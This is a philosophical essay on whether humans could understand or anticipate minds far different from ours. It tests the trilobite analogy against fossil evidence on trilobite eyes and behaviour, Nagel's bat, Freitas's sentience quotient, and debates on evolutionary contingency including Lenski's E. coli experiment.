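# Can We Understand or Anticipate Minds Radically Different from Ours?

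## What does the comparison with trilobites claim?

Philosophers of mind, biologists, astronomers who look for life elsewhere and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have all asked whether humans can understand or anticipate minds radically different from their own, such as those of animals, extraterrestrials or future machines. Pessimists often argue by analogy with a simpler animal, such as the trilobite. In their view, a trilobite could not have understood or anticipated a human being, and there may be minds that exceed ours as far as ours exceed the trilobite's. They conclude that we should expect to understand or anticipate such minds no better than a trilobite could have understood or anticipated us.

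Trilobites were marine arthropods, the group of joint-legged animals that includes insects, spiders and crabs. Palaeontologists have described more than 22,000 species. Some hunted or scavenged on the sea floor, while others filtered food from the water, and the largest grew to more than 70 centimetres. Holmes and Budd (2022), in *Reassessing a cryptic history of early trilobite evolution*, date their abrupt appearance in the fossil record to about 521 million years ago, and find serious difficulties with the older assumption that they had a long earlier history missing from that record. The last trilobites died out in the mass extinction at the end of the Permian, about 252 million years ago, after a prolonged decline in diversity and abundance (*A moment from before 365 Ma frozen in time and space*).

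Trilobites are very distant cousins of humans, not ancestors, so picturing a trilobite failing to foresee its own descendants gets the genealogy wrong. Trilobites were arthropods, which belong to the protostomes, while humans are vertebrates, which belong to the deuterostomes. These are the two main branches of the bilaterians, animals with a left and a right side. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, a study that estimates the ages of lineages from the genes of living animals and from dated fossils, puts the first split among bilaterians between 582 and 569 million years ago. The date is disputed, and *Uncertainty in the Timing of Origin of Animals* places the split earlier, around 635 million years ago. Either way, the two lines separated tens of millions of years before the first known trilobite.

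### A family of animal comparisons

The trilobite comparison is one variant among several, and no particular writer seems to deserve credit for it. Today in Science History's *Trilobite Quotes* reproduces a passage about alien life from a web page of the American television series NOVA. In it, the question of whether you would "share drinks with a trilobite" illustrates the claim that members of different civilisations in the galaxy would hardly get along, because their civilisations would differ in development by thousands or millions of years.

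The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made a better-known comparison of this kind. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and thought that the world would then differ from the human past as much as humans differ from "the lower animals". He added that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He also claimed that the world after this event is unknowable, which led to a dispute involving a comparison with goldfish. In an essay published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, the astronomer Martin Rees writes that the creatures that watch the sun die in six billion years will be as different from us as we are from insects. In a 2023 interview reproduced in *Douglas Hofstadter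 changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter feared that AI would become as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to cockroaches.

The physicist David Wolpert suspects that his dog cannot imagine that people make its food can out of rock. In the same excerpt, published in 2022 by his research institute, the Santa Fe Institute, he wonders whether the dog could even know that such ideas exist. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, raises the same worry about humans, whose language he considers "horribly limited". In Daniel Quinn's novel *Ishmael*, a jellyfish living half a billion years ago tells a visiting anthropologist a history of the universe that culminates in the arrival of jellyfish.

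Each animal comparison makes a different point. Quinn uses a jellyfish to illustrate vanity, because it thinks the story ends with its own kind. Vinge uses rabbits to illustrate who controls whom, and Hofstadter uses cockroaches to make a point about comprehension. Wolpert uses a dog to illustrate something worse than failing to understand, which is not even suspecting that there is anything to understand. A reader can accept one of these points and reject another.

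Many people who write about minds far beyond ours use animal comparisons because they can't give direct examples. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer discusses the options open to a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. He observes that no human can give an example of an option that humans could not have dreamed of, so he imagines humans whose task is to serve ants and considers what the ants would make of the results. Vinge made a similar admission about the period after his singularity: "I have only analogies to point to". This is a fair excuse for the method, but it leaves the argument relying entirely on the animal comparison, which helps us imagine minds far beyond ours without adding evidence that there are any.

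### The argument in premises

Put as an argument, the comparison comes to this:

1. A trilobite could neither understand nor anticipate a human mind.
2. Some possible minds stand to humans as humans stand to trilobites.
3. What defeats the trilobite is the size of the gap, and not its lack of any power to reason about minds.

Therefore humans can neither understand nor anticipate those minds.

The conclusion does not follow without Premise 3, which usually goes unstated. A pebble cannot understand a chess player, but this does not imply that chess players must be unable to understand anything that exceeds them as far as they exceed pebbles. The pebble fails because it understands nothing at all, not because it is too far below the chess player. If a trilobite could not represent any mind, including its own, then its failure resembles the pebble's and has little bearing on creatures that often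 think about minds.

Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the ability to model the beliefs and intentions of other agents, and Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?* reports a consensus that other primates have it, perhaps in a more limited form. A chimpanzee can therefore reason about minds, yet it will never follow a lecture on monetary policy. This makes it much better evidence for premise 3 than a trilobite, because the simpler the animal, the easier it is to explain its failure by a missing faculty. But the gap between chimpanzees and humans is also much smaller, so someone who wants the most dramatic conclusion will choose a simpler animal.

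A defender of premise 3 could reply that there may be faculties as far beyond theory of mind and language as these are beyond a trilobite's reflexes, and that a creature without them couldn't notice the lack. This is possible, but it changes the argument. The obstacle to our understanding would then be a particular missing faculty, and the defender needs to give some reason to think that such a faculty exists.

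Premise 2 is disputed. In *The True Nature of Aliens*, the introduction to a set of essays on the search for life, Shostak suggests that most of the cognitive capability in the cosmos may be far beyond ours. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* defends the contrary view, citing the biologist John Maynard Smith, who ranked human language with the rise of sexual reproduction and of multicellular life as a major transition in evolution. On this account, human intelligence arose from a break in the scale of animal cleverness, so we can't simply extend that scale upwards past ourselves. The break may well be real, but that leaves open whether there is another above us. Conitzer also doubts that humans have nearly reached a ceiling, given how recently they appeared.

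To test premise 1, we have to ask what can be known about a trilobite's mind, and whether anyone in the Cambrian, the period in which trilobites first appear, could have foreseen human minds. If even a brilliant observer would have failed, the trilobite's failure to anticipate us was not due to its intellect, which would also weaken premise 3. Premise 2 depends on whether there are thoughts that no human could think. Premise 3 depends mainly on whether a weaker mind can predict a stronger one, and also on whether all minds share features that one could predict without having met them. People have already partly tested the conclusion by making predictions about artificial systems and trying to understand them once they were built.

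### Understanding and anticipation

"Understand" covers at least four achievements, and to understand a mind is to grasp one or more of the following about it:

- What its experience is like. A man born without a sense of smell can know that his sister loves the smell of coffee, and can make her a pot every morning, without knowing what she enjoys.
- What its concepts mean. A visitor at a cricket match hears that a fielder is standing at "silly mid-off". The words are plain English, and he has no idea what they mean until somebody explains.
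- How its mechanism works. A doctor who knows how caffeine acts on the brain can say why her patient lies awake at three in the morning.
- Why it acts as it does. A woman sees her neighbour sprint down the street towards a bus and knows that he does not want to be late for work.

People often have one of these without the other. The doctor may never have drunk coffee, and the woman at the window doesn't need to know any neuroscience. Philosophers have concentrated on experience, especially in two cases that Conitzer discusses. Thomas Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat, and Frank Jackson imagined a scientist who knows all the science of colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and does not know what it is like to see red. Conitzer imagines an AI in a similar position, which far surpasses humans in every intellectual respect, including neuroscience, but has no access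 to what being human is like. So even a far more intelligent mind may lack some kinds of understanding.

Premises 1 and 3 therefore need clarification. A trilobite presumably failed to understand humans in all four ways, but a human faced with a radically different mind could fail in one of these ways and still succeed in the others.

Anticipating a mind, by contrast, means saying something true and specific about it before it exists or before anyone has observed it. Parents expecting a first child anticipate a mind when they say that the child will be afraid of strangers for a time before its first birthday and will later speak the family's language. Remarks such as "it will have some thoughts" are not specific enough to count, because they would be true of any mind.

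There are two ways to predict how a mind will behave, whether or not it exists yet. Action prediction is about the particular steps it will take. A barista who starts making a flat white when a regular customer walks in is predicting what the customer will order. Outcome prediction is about the result the mind will reach. A householder who calls a plumber doesn't know which pipe he will cut or which tool he will pick up first, but she is fairly sure that he will stop the leak. Because she can predict the outcome without predicting the actions, someone who denies that we can predict a superior mind should say which kind of prediction they mean.

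Neither understanding nor anticipation guarantees the other. A biographer may understand her subject very well even though nobody foresaw that someone like him would exist. A sheepdog breeder can anticipate that the next litter will want to herd without knowing what it is like to be a dog or how a dog's brain produces the urge.

A weaker mind may be unable to foresee what a stronger one will do, and it may also be unable to understand it afterwards. Conitzer's ants have both problems. In one of his stories, the humans who serve the ants get their satisfaction from killing anteaters. They set up vast anteater farms, release the animals beside the colonies and spear them, sometimes too late to save the ants. The ants could not have foreseen the farms, and nobody could have explained the farms to them afterwards, because they have no way to form the concept. In another story, the humans can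 tell the ants where food and predators are, but cannot explain an infectious disease that is destroying the colonies. Conitzer contrasts the farms with a stock example in AI safety, the machine that turns every available resource into paperclips. People may fail to foresee that outcome, but they immediately see how it came about once somebody describes it.

People often fail to predict things that they can understand afterwards, as readers of detective novels do when the last chapter explains the crime. Failing to understand something even after it has happened, with all the evidence available and someone patiently explaining it, is much rarer and much more serious. Examples of the first failure do not show that we are liable to the second. Comparisons with animals make the two easy to confuse because a trilobite would have been subject to both.

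### Different minds and superior minds

Being different from us and being superior to us are also separate claims. In the essay published by CSER, the creatures at the death of the sun are as *different* from us as we are from insects. A paragraph later, the products of future technology may surpass us intellectually "by as much as we surpass a bug". A bat that finds its way by echoes has a mind different from a human one, but hardly superior to it. A human mind run at a million times the usual speed would be superior in how much it could do in an afternoon, but otherwise familiar. Vinge called this second case "weak superhumanity" and thought it less interesting. He suggested that a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand years would still arrive at no human insight. By "strong superhumanity" he meant a mind that is more than a fast human, though he conceded that it was hard to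 say precisely what that would be like.

Superiority is less simple than the phrase "as we stand to trilobites" suggests. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, on his site The Technium, criticizes the habit of drawing intelligence as a single line with a small animal at one end and a genius at the other. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* applies a similar view to machines, arguing that odd errors do not by themselves show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, nor does an excellent IQ test score show that it has broad abilities. If that is right, a mind may be far above us in some respects and below us in others, so we could not measure a single distance between it and us and compare that with our distance from a trilobite. This complicates premise 2 but does not refute it, because a many-sided view of intelligence still allows for a mind that is ahead of us in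 nearly every respect.

The distinction between difference and superiority matters to the argument because only difference is mutual. A trilobite is as strange to a human as a human would be to a trilobite. If strangeness were what kept minds from understanding each other, people should be as baffled by trilobites as trilobites would have been by people. We can check whether they are by studying fossils and the trilobites' living relatives.

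## What can we know about a trilobite's mind?

Nobody can watch a trilobite or record signals from its nerves, so claims about its mind depend on fossils and on comparisons with living animals. These claims require several inferences, some much safer than others.

### Eyes

Trilobites had compound eyes from their first appearance in the fossil record, and *The median eyes of trilobites* distinguishes two main kinds. Holochroal eyes, the older and more common kind, have small, closely packed lenses, sometimes several thousand of them. Schizochroal eyes, which only the suborder Phacopina had, have fewer and larger lenses, often half a lens's width apart.

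*A 390 million-year-old hyper-compound eye in Devonian phacopid trilobites* (Schoenemann, Clarkson and colleagues, 2021) compares holochroal eyes with the apposition eyes of many insects and crustaceans that are active by day. *Insights into a 429-million-year-old compound eye* explains how apposition eyes work. Each eye contains up to 30,000 nearly identical units, separated by pigment cells that stop light from leaking between them. In each unit, a lens directs light onto a rod of light-sensitive material, and the cells there send an electrical signal to the brain. Each unit therefore registers one small patch of the scene. If trilobite eyes worked in the same way, an eye with 3,000 lenses gave an image of about 3,000 points, about as many as the pixels in a square icon 55 pixels wide. Because the lenses sit in a rigid shell, researchers can also measure which way each one points and work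 out how much of its surroundings the animal could see.

In the fossils these lenses consist of calcite, the mineral that makes up chalk. *Why did the UV-A-induced photoluminescent blue–green glow in trilobite eyes and exoskeletons not cause problems for trilobites?* describes them as unique among animals and attributes their advantage under water to calcite's high refractive index, a measure of how much a material slows light. A lens bends light more strongly the more its index differs from that of its surroundings. Calcite has an index of about 1.65 and seawater 1.334, a difference of about 0.32. Most other arthropods have lenses of chitin, whose index is usually 1.46, only 0.13 above that of seawater. The lenses of the Phacopina also have an internal structure that probably corrected the blur such thick lenses would otherwise cause, as the palaeontologist Euan Clarkson and the physicist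 Riccardo Levi-Setti proposed in the 1970s. So the eyes of some trilobites may have formed fairly sharp images.

Specialists dispute several parts of this picture. In 2019, Johan Lindgren and colleagues reported calcite lenses in fossil crane flies, whose living relatives have lenses of chitin, and suggested that trilobite lenses too had turned to calcite only after death. Specialists also disagree about what lay below the lenses, where little survives. The zoologist Gerhard Scholtz and his colleagues reported that the eyes of two trilobite species contained crystalline cones, transparent bodies that help to focus light in insects and crustaceans. Schoenemann and Clarkson (2021), in *Points of view in understanding trilobite eyes*, objected that the structures in one of the species were probably the remains of long lenses. Scholtz, Staude and Dunlop (2021) rejected the criticism in *Reply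 to “Points of view in understanding trilobite eyes”*. Schoenemann and colleagues also argue that in the Phacopina a small compound eye lay under each large lens. If so, the image may have been much finer than the number of lenses suggests.

The weakest step in reasoning from a trilobite's eyes to its mind, though, is the one from the eye to the brain. We can infer from a good lens what light reached the receptors, but not what the brain did with the signals. A security light, for example, may have a decent camera but use it only to detect movement.

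### Blind trilobites in single file

Vannier, Vidal and colleagues (2019), in *Collective behaviour in 480-million-year-old trilobite arthropods from Morocco*, studied *Ampyx priscus*, a blind trilobite about two centimetres long. One long spine projected forwards from its head and two even longer ones trailed behind. In the Moroccan rocks, groups of 3 to 22 animals lie in lines, nearly all facing the same way, and neighbours often touch through their spines. Vannier and colleagues think that the animals were travelling in single file when sediment from a storm buried them, and they reject several other explanations:

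- Currents may have swept the bodies into rows. But currents would hardly have left almost every animal facing the same way, and only one of the 105 lay upside down.
- The animals may have been sheltering in a burrow, as the palaeontologists Brian Chatterton and Richard Fortey suggested for similar lines. Vannier and colleagues found no sign of burrow walls in the surrounding rock, though they cut sections through only two slabs.
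- They may have gathered to feed. But food would have drawn them into a line only if it lay in a long, narrow strip, and animals filtering food from a current would more likely sit side by side.
- They may have been moulting together. That would have left cast-off shells, whereas these skeletons are complete.

Vannier and colleagues leave two explanations open. A storm may have sent the animals towards calmer, deeper water. Storms seem to do this to spiny lobsters, which migrate in single file and keep touching the lobster ahead. Or the trilobites may have been travelling to a spawning ground, which would fit the near absence of young ones. Both could be true at different times. A related trilobite without the front spine formed lines that were less consistent in direction, which gives some support to the idea that *Ampyx* used its spines to keep in line. But the fossils retain little of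 the original shell, and a microscope search found no receptors for touch or smell.

Vannier and colleagues infer from the positions of the bodies that the trilobites moved together, then that they signalled to each other, and finally that their nervous systems could process those signals. The last step, to what the researchers call "neural complexity", is the weakest, because an animal can keep in line by following a single rule, such as "stay in contact with whatever is in front". Pine processionary caterpillars travel head to tail by following scent trails and the feel of bristles, and the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre once watched a file of them circle the rim of a pot for days. The Moroccan lines are good evidence that trilobites responded to each other, but we can learn very little from them about what, if anything, the animals thought.

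### Tracks and living relatives

Trilobites probably also left marks in the mud. Palaeontologists attribute many fossil trails and shallow pits to them, and some of the pits cut into worm burrows, as if the animal had dug for the worm. If so, trilobites could detect prey that they could not see. However, the animal that made a trace is seldom preserved beside it, so another arthropod may have dug the pits, and a pit can also cross a burrow by chance. Finding bodies and tracks together would help identify the maker, but no tracks seem to accompany the *Ampyx* lines. Vannier and colleagues suggest that the animals left no deep prints or that the sea floor was unsuited to preserving them.

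We can fill some of the gaps by comparing trilobites with living arthropods. If the living groups on either side of trilobites in the family tree share an ability, their common ancestor probably had it, and trilobites probably inherited it. Insects, crustaceans and spiders can all learn from experience, so trilobites probably could too. Vannier and colleagues point out that many arthropods already had sophisticated brains and sense organs in the Cambrian, but add that we can often only guess what these could do.

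This reasoning is weakest where the living groups differ, because it then matters which of them trilobites were closest to. A bee, for example, is a very different model for a trilobite's mind than a horseshoe crab. This is partly why researchers argue about crystalline cones, which insects and crustaceans have but spiders and horseshoe crabs do not. Scholtz and colleagues discussed their finding in connection with the idea that trilobites were close relatives of insects and crustaceans.

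### The umwelt

Findings about an animal's senses can be combined into an account of its "umwelt", the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's (1864–1944) word for the world as an animal experiences it through its senses and needs. He distinguished this from the surroundings an outside observer would describe.

His best-known example, from a 1934 book, is a female tick that needs a meal of blood before she can lay her eggs. The birdsong and colours of the forest play no part in her life. She has no eyes, but her light-sensitive skin guides her to the tip of a twig. She waits there, possibly for years, until she smells butyric acid, which comes from the skin glands of mammals, and then she lets go. If she lands on something warm, she feels her way to a patch with little hair, bores into the skin and drinks.

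We can fill in some of a trilobite's umwelt in the same way. *Ampyx* saw nothing, but it could probably feel a neighbour's spine and perhaps smell the neighbour. A trilobite with large eyes also saw shapes or movement.

Knowing an animal's umwelt can explain behaviour that would otherwise look senseless. In *Xenopsychology*, an essay about alien minds for the magazine *Analog*, Freitas (1984) imagines a creature with an acute sense of humidity and air pressure. When the weather turns, it burrows furiously, smears tree sap on its pelt and mates with every female nearby. The creature is feeling what Freitas calls "badweather", but human visitors wonder whether they are watching madness, fear or lust. Once they discover this sense, they can explain what triggers the behaviour and predict when it will happen again, but they still don't know how badweather feels.

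### Nagel's bat

Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, explains why it is so hard to know how another creature's experience feels. He says an animal has conscious experience if there is something it is like to be that animal, for the animal itself. He assumes bats meet this condition because they are mammals. He chooses them over wasps and flounders because the more distant an animal is from us, the less confident people are that it has any experience at all.

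Most bats find their way by echolocation, emitting rapid, high-pitched cries and detecting the echoes. No human sense works like this, so Nagel sees no reason to suppose that echolocation feels like anything we can experience or imagine. Trying harder to imagine it doesn't help, because we can only draw on our own experience. A man can picture himself with webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth at dusk and hanging upside down in an attic all day, but he learns from this only what it would be like for *him* to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat. We may suppose that bats feel some version of pain, fear and hunger, but we can't conceive of the specific character of these feelings.

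Nagel then considers whether science could supply what imagination cannot. Science usually advances by leaving particular points of view behind. A Martian without sight could still understand lightning, because there is more to lightning than how it looks to people. But when we study an experience, we seem to want to understand how it is for the one who has it. Nagel argues that leaving the bat's point of view behind therefore takes us further from its experience. He concludes that nobody yet understands how an experience could be a physical process, not that minds are non-physical. He also infers that some facts are beyond the reach of human concepts, which bears more on premise 2 than on trilobites.

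Nagel allowed that we could partly understand what it is like to be a bat, though people sometimes take him to mean that we can know nothing about it. Some blind people detect nearby objects by making clicks or tapping a cane, and he thought someone who knew what this was like might roughly imagine a bat's much finer sonar. He also proposed an "objective phenomenology", which would describe at least part of an experience to beings who could never have it. Later, replying to the psychologist Carolyn Ristau, Nagel complained that she had misrepresented him on this point, and said the discoveries she described about bats were just what he had envisioned.

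### Akins's reply

The philosopher Kathleen Akins was more optimistic. In *What is it Like to Be Boring and Myopic?*, Akins (1993) argued that studying an animal from the outside brings us closer to its experience. *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness*, a critique of her work, describes two kinds of result she had in mind. If an animal's nervous system cannot detect something, as a monkey's cannot detect infrared light, that limits the animal's experience. And if an animal can tell red from green, the two colors probably look different to it.

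Akins argued from the physiology of bats that their sonar probably does not represent moths and trees as objects, and that a bat may have no point of view at all. Many neurons in a bat's auditory cortex respond to only one aspect of an echo, and as the bat closes in on an insect it drops information that it no longer needs. She compared the system to an instrument panel with dials for the prey's distance, direction and so on. A tiny pilot could fly the bat by reading the dials, but a fairly simple control system could do the same job without a pilot.

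According to the critique, neurons involved in human conscious perception are often just as specialised. When a moth dodges at the last moment, the bat carries on as if it remembered what it was chasing, rather than restarting its search. Bats also see better than people used to think and can steer by landmarks, so they could have a point of view even if their sonar contributed nothing to it. These are good reasons to doubt Akins's conclusion about bats, but not her method, because the critique also relies on physiology and behaviour.

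The neuroscientist James Simmons, who has studied echolocation, gives a more modest account of what bats perceive. He thinks they keep the timing of the nerve signals as part of what they perceive, rather than converting echoes entirely into something like a picture. If he is right, people who imagine sonar as seeing in the dark are making a mistake that research can correct.

None of this reveals how sonar feels, and according to the critique, Akins admits that she has no reply to Nagel's central puzzle and sets it aside. But *A bat without qualities?* (Akins, 1993) questions whether we understand the puzzle as well as we think. Akins examines the common assumption that science can describe what a perception represents but must leave out how it feels. In her summary in Simon Fraser University's *Recent Articles & Abstracts*, she grants that the two seem easy to separate when someone hears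 middle C or sees a red patch on a white wall. With a more complex scene, she says, we cannot explain what a "purely qualitative" experience, one that represented nothing, would be. If she is right, we don't know in advance what science would leave out. This weakens the case that science must always leave something out, but doesn't rule it out.

### What we understand of a trilobite

Of the four kinds of understanding, we do best at explaining why a trilobite acted as it did. *Ampyx* probably walked in line to escape storms or to reach a spawning ground. This still falls short of how we understand a neighbour running for a bus, who has a reason he could tell us. Our explanation of the trilobites covers only what set them moving and how moving benefited them. They need not have had any idea of a storm or of spawning.

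We know part of the mechanism. Researchers can calculate how a trilobite's lens bent light and make a fair guess at the general plan of the nervous system behind it, but the connections between its neurons are lost. Akins could draw on recordings from a bat's auditory cortex, but no one will be able to make such recordings from a trilobite.

We know almost nothing about a trilobite's concepts, including whether it had any. Many trilobites could roll up when threatened, as woodlice do. If any passing shadow was enough to trigger this, we would have little reason to credit the animal with the concept of a predator. To find out, an experimenter would have to show a living trilobite harmless shadows and see whether it learned to ignore some of them. Even then, the result might have a simpler explanation than a concept.

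We understand least about its experience. Nagel assumed that there is something it is like to be a bat, and he chose bats over wasps because people are less sure that wasps have experience at all. The same doubt applies to trilobites. Freitas quotes the neurologist H. Chandler Elliot, who says that if someone deftly snips off a feeding wasp's abdomen, the head may go on sucking with no obvious distress. A trilobite may have been equally indifferent to its own body, or it may have felt pain. Fossils don't settle the question, and experiments on living arthropods would settle it only if we knew which behaviour was a reliable sign of experience.

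Much of our ignorance about trilobites comes from the fact that they are dead and their soft parts have rotted. Biologists can record from a living arthropod's nerves and test what it learns, whereas a trilobite could not even have begun to study a living human. Humans and trilobites are equally strange to each other, so strangeness cannot explain this difference. But this doesn't prove that humans could make similar progress with a mind superior to theirs, because here they have all the advantages.

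### Can the gap be measured?

To say that some mind stands to us as we stand to trilobites, we would need a way to compare the two distances. Freitas proposed one such measure, the sentience quotient (SQ). He divides the number of bits that a brain processes per second, *I*, by its mass in kilograms, *M*, and takes the logarithm to base 10:

SQ = log₁₀(*I* / *M*)

Each point on this scale is therefore a tenfold increase in *I* / *M*. Freitas calculates the human SQ from a single neuron, which he says has a mass of about 10⁻¹⁰ kilograms and processes 1,000 to 3,000 bits per second. At 1,000 bits per second, *I* / *M* is 10³ / 10⁻¹⁰ = 10¹³, so the human SQ is 13. At 3,000 bits per second, it is about 13.5.

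For the physical maximum he uses an argument by Hans Bremermann of the University of California at Berkeley. Information needs matter or energy to carry it, and quantum mechanics limits how finely and quickly anyone can measure that energy. This allows at most *mc*² / *h* bits per second, or about 10⁵⁰ for each kilogram, where *m* is the mass, *c* the speed of light and *h* Planck's constant. For the minimum he proposes, partly as a joke, a brain that consists of one neuron with the mass of the universe and takes the age of the universe to process one bit.

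| Brain or system | SQ according to Freitas |
|---|---|
| Slowest and heaviest conceivable brain | −70 |
| Plants in general | about −2 |
| Venus flytrap | about +1 |
| Cray-1, a supercomputer of the 1970s | about +9 |
| Human | +13 |
| Physical maximum | +50 |

On this scale, humans are about 15 points above most plants and 37 points below the maximum. Freitas suspected that two minds might be too far apart to converse. He thought messages across a gap of ten points or more could not mean very much, and he wondered what a being with an SQ of 50 could have to say to us.

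His evidence was that people can do little more to communicate with plants than water and fertilise them. But people can't converse with plants because plants have no language, and processing information a million times faster would not give them one. A wide gap also doesn't prevent the higher-scoring mind from understanding the lower one. The Venus flytrap is about 12 points below us, yet Freitas himself explains that it snaps shut when it registers two touches within 20 seconds.

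The SQ measures how much information a brain processes for its weight, not how much it understands. A television decoding a documentary about trilobites processes millions of bits per second without understanding the documentary. Freitas partly agrees. He says the SQ gives only a brain's potential, and that a brain with a high SQ could still be very stupid if it were badly designed or very small.

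Dividing by mass also hides differences in brain size. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, but they multiply processing and weight by the same amount, so a single neuron in a dish also scores 13. Using total processing instead would put humans far ahead of honeybees, but it would probably put elephants, which have about three times as many neurons as we do, ahead of humans. With the SQ as Freitas defines it, everything from insects to mammals scores within a few points of humans. A trilobite's brain was also made of neurons, so it would presumably score about the same as a human's, and the SQ therefore cannot measure the gap that premise 2 is about.

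## Could anyone in the Cambrian have foreseen human minds?

No animal alive in the Cambrian could have foreseen human minds. But suppose that a scientist from another planet visits Earth about 508 million years ago, in the middle of the period. She knows all the physics, chemistry and genetics that people know today, and she understands natural selection. She can keep bacteria in flasks and watch them evolve. But the only life on Earth she knows is what is alive at the time or already preserved as fossils. She dredges up trilobites, worms and a few small swimming animals with a stiff rod along the back, and she has to predict what kinds of mind their descendants will have.

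If a trilobite had a language and knew mathematics, she could at least imagine an animal that talks and counts. If she still could not predict human minds, the obstacle would be the unpredictability of evolution, not her lack of intellect. A pessimist might welcome this result as proof that even a brilliant forecaster can fail, but his argument would then be about how predictable the process that produces a mind is, not about how different two minds are.

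### Gould and the Burgess Shale

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought nobody in the Cambrian could have foreseen human minds. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he wrote about the Burgess Shale, a deposit in the Canadian Rockies that preserves soft-bodied Cambrian animals. Gould believed these animals had a wider range of basic body plans than all the animals alive today. Most of the body plans later disappeared, and he found nothing about the survivors that would have let an observer pick them out in advance. He took one of the animals, a swimmer a few centimetres long called *Pikaia*, for an early relative of the vertebrates. If its kind had died out, fish and people might never have evolved.

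Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to some point in the past and letting it run again. Even after a million replays, he wrote, "I doubt that anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again". Biologists call this dependence on the accidents of history contingency. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, point out that Gould never formally defined the word, and people have taken it in two ways. It can mean that identical starting points lead to different results, because mutations occur at random. It can also mean that a small difference early on changes everything that follows. Random mutation could make the visitor's prediction wrong even if she knew every gene on Earth. If small differences matter that much, she would need to know every gene to predict correctly.

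Palaeontologists have since assigned many of the strangest Burgess animals to early branches of living groups, so fewer body plans died out than Gould thought. Even so, it was hard to tell which lineages would do well. Guessing which group would produce the cleverest animals, the visitor might sensibly have chosen the arthropods, which already had compound eyes and, in many cases, sophisticated brains.

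### Conway Morris and the octopus's eye

Simon Conway Morris, one of the palaeontologists whose work on the Burgess Shale Gould celebrated, came to the opposite conclusion. In *The Paradoxes of Evolutionary Convergence*, he calls the evolution of something like a human "an inevitability". He says he is looking for agreement between the history of life and his Christian faith, but his evidence does not depend on that faith.

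This evidence is convergence, in which separate lineages evolve the same solution. Humans and octopuses both have camera eyes, in which a lens focuses an image onto a retina. Their last common ancestor had at most a simple eye-spot, so the two lineages must have evolved camera eyes separately. Some jellyfish have camera eyes too. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that image-forming eyes of all kinds evolved perhaps 40 times. The visitor could have expected something like this, because optics allows only a few ways of forming an image, and an animal that can see its food and its enemies has an obvious advantage.

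Conway Morris also denies that mass extinctions send evolution in a new direction. Mammals were already diversifying before the extinction that killed the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Without that extinction, he argues, mammals would still have taken over the temperate regions once the planet cooled, and tool-using primates would have followed. In his view, a mass extinction only produces the same result some 50 million years sooner. Nobody can test this, because we have only one history.

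There are good reasons to be cautious about his argument. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that separately evolved eyes are not entirely independent. All of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and share some of the genes that control eye development, which the common ancestor already had. Lists of convergences also leave out the cases where a trait did not evolve. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times among mammals, but Blount and colleagues note that we seldom know how many other lineages faced similar conditions and did not evolve them. They also list animals with no counterpart elsewhere, including elephants, chameleons and the human lineage. Nothing like a human evolved in New Zealand, which had no native ground-living mammals. The animals that did evolve there included moas, flightless parrots and a bat that spends part of its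 time on the ground.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Biologists can replay the tape of life on a small scale, though Gould lamented that nobody could. In 1988, the microbiologist Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. Each lives in a flask of liquid containing a little glucose, and every day a researcher moves a hundredth of each population to a fresh flask. Every 500 generations, the team freezes a sample of each population, which it can later revive. By 2018, the populations had passed 65,000 generations. Humans, at 25 years per generation, would take more than 1.6 million years to go through that many.

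The 12 populations evolved alike in many ways. All of them grew faster than their ancestor and had larger cells. Mutations often affected the same genes in several populations, though rarely at the same point within a gene.

The one big exception involved citrate, which is also in the liquid but which *E. coli* normally can't feed on when oxygen is present. Biologists use this inability to help define the species. After more than 31,000 generations, about 15 years into the experiment, one population evolved the ability to eat citrate, and its numbers rose several-fold. *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015) reports that bacteria without the ability lived alongside the citrate eaters for more than 10,000 further generations before dying out.

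Perhaps the cause was a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any of the flasks at any time. Or perhaps earlier mutations had to occur first. In a study published in 2008, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested these explanations by reviving frozen bacteria from 16 points in the population's history and replaying its evolution thousands of times. If one rare mutation had been enough, the oldest bacteria should have been as likely to produce citrate eaters as later ones. But citrate eaters appeared only in replays that started from generation 20,000 or later, which suggests that some preparatory mutation had occurred by then.

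Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, investigated why the change took so long. As Blount and colleagues summarise the research, eating citrate would have been slightly useful to the ancestor, but mutations that improved growth on glucose were far more useful, and bacteria with those mutations crowded out any rare citrate eaters. The bacteria then became so well adapted to glucose that eating citrate harmed them. Later mutations made it slightly useful again, and by then competition had eased enough for the citrate eaters to survive and improve. The visitor could have sequenced the ancestor's entire genome without predicting these changes.

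An outcome that is a fluke in one environment may be much easier to produce in another, though. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, note that no further citrate eaters arose in the experiment over another 20 years. But an earlier study they had worked on obtained such bacteria by selecting intensely for the ability to eat citrate.

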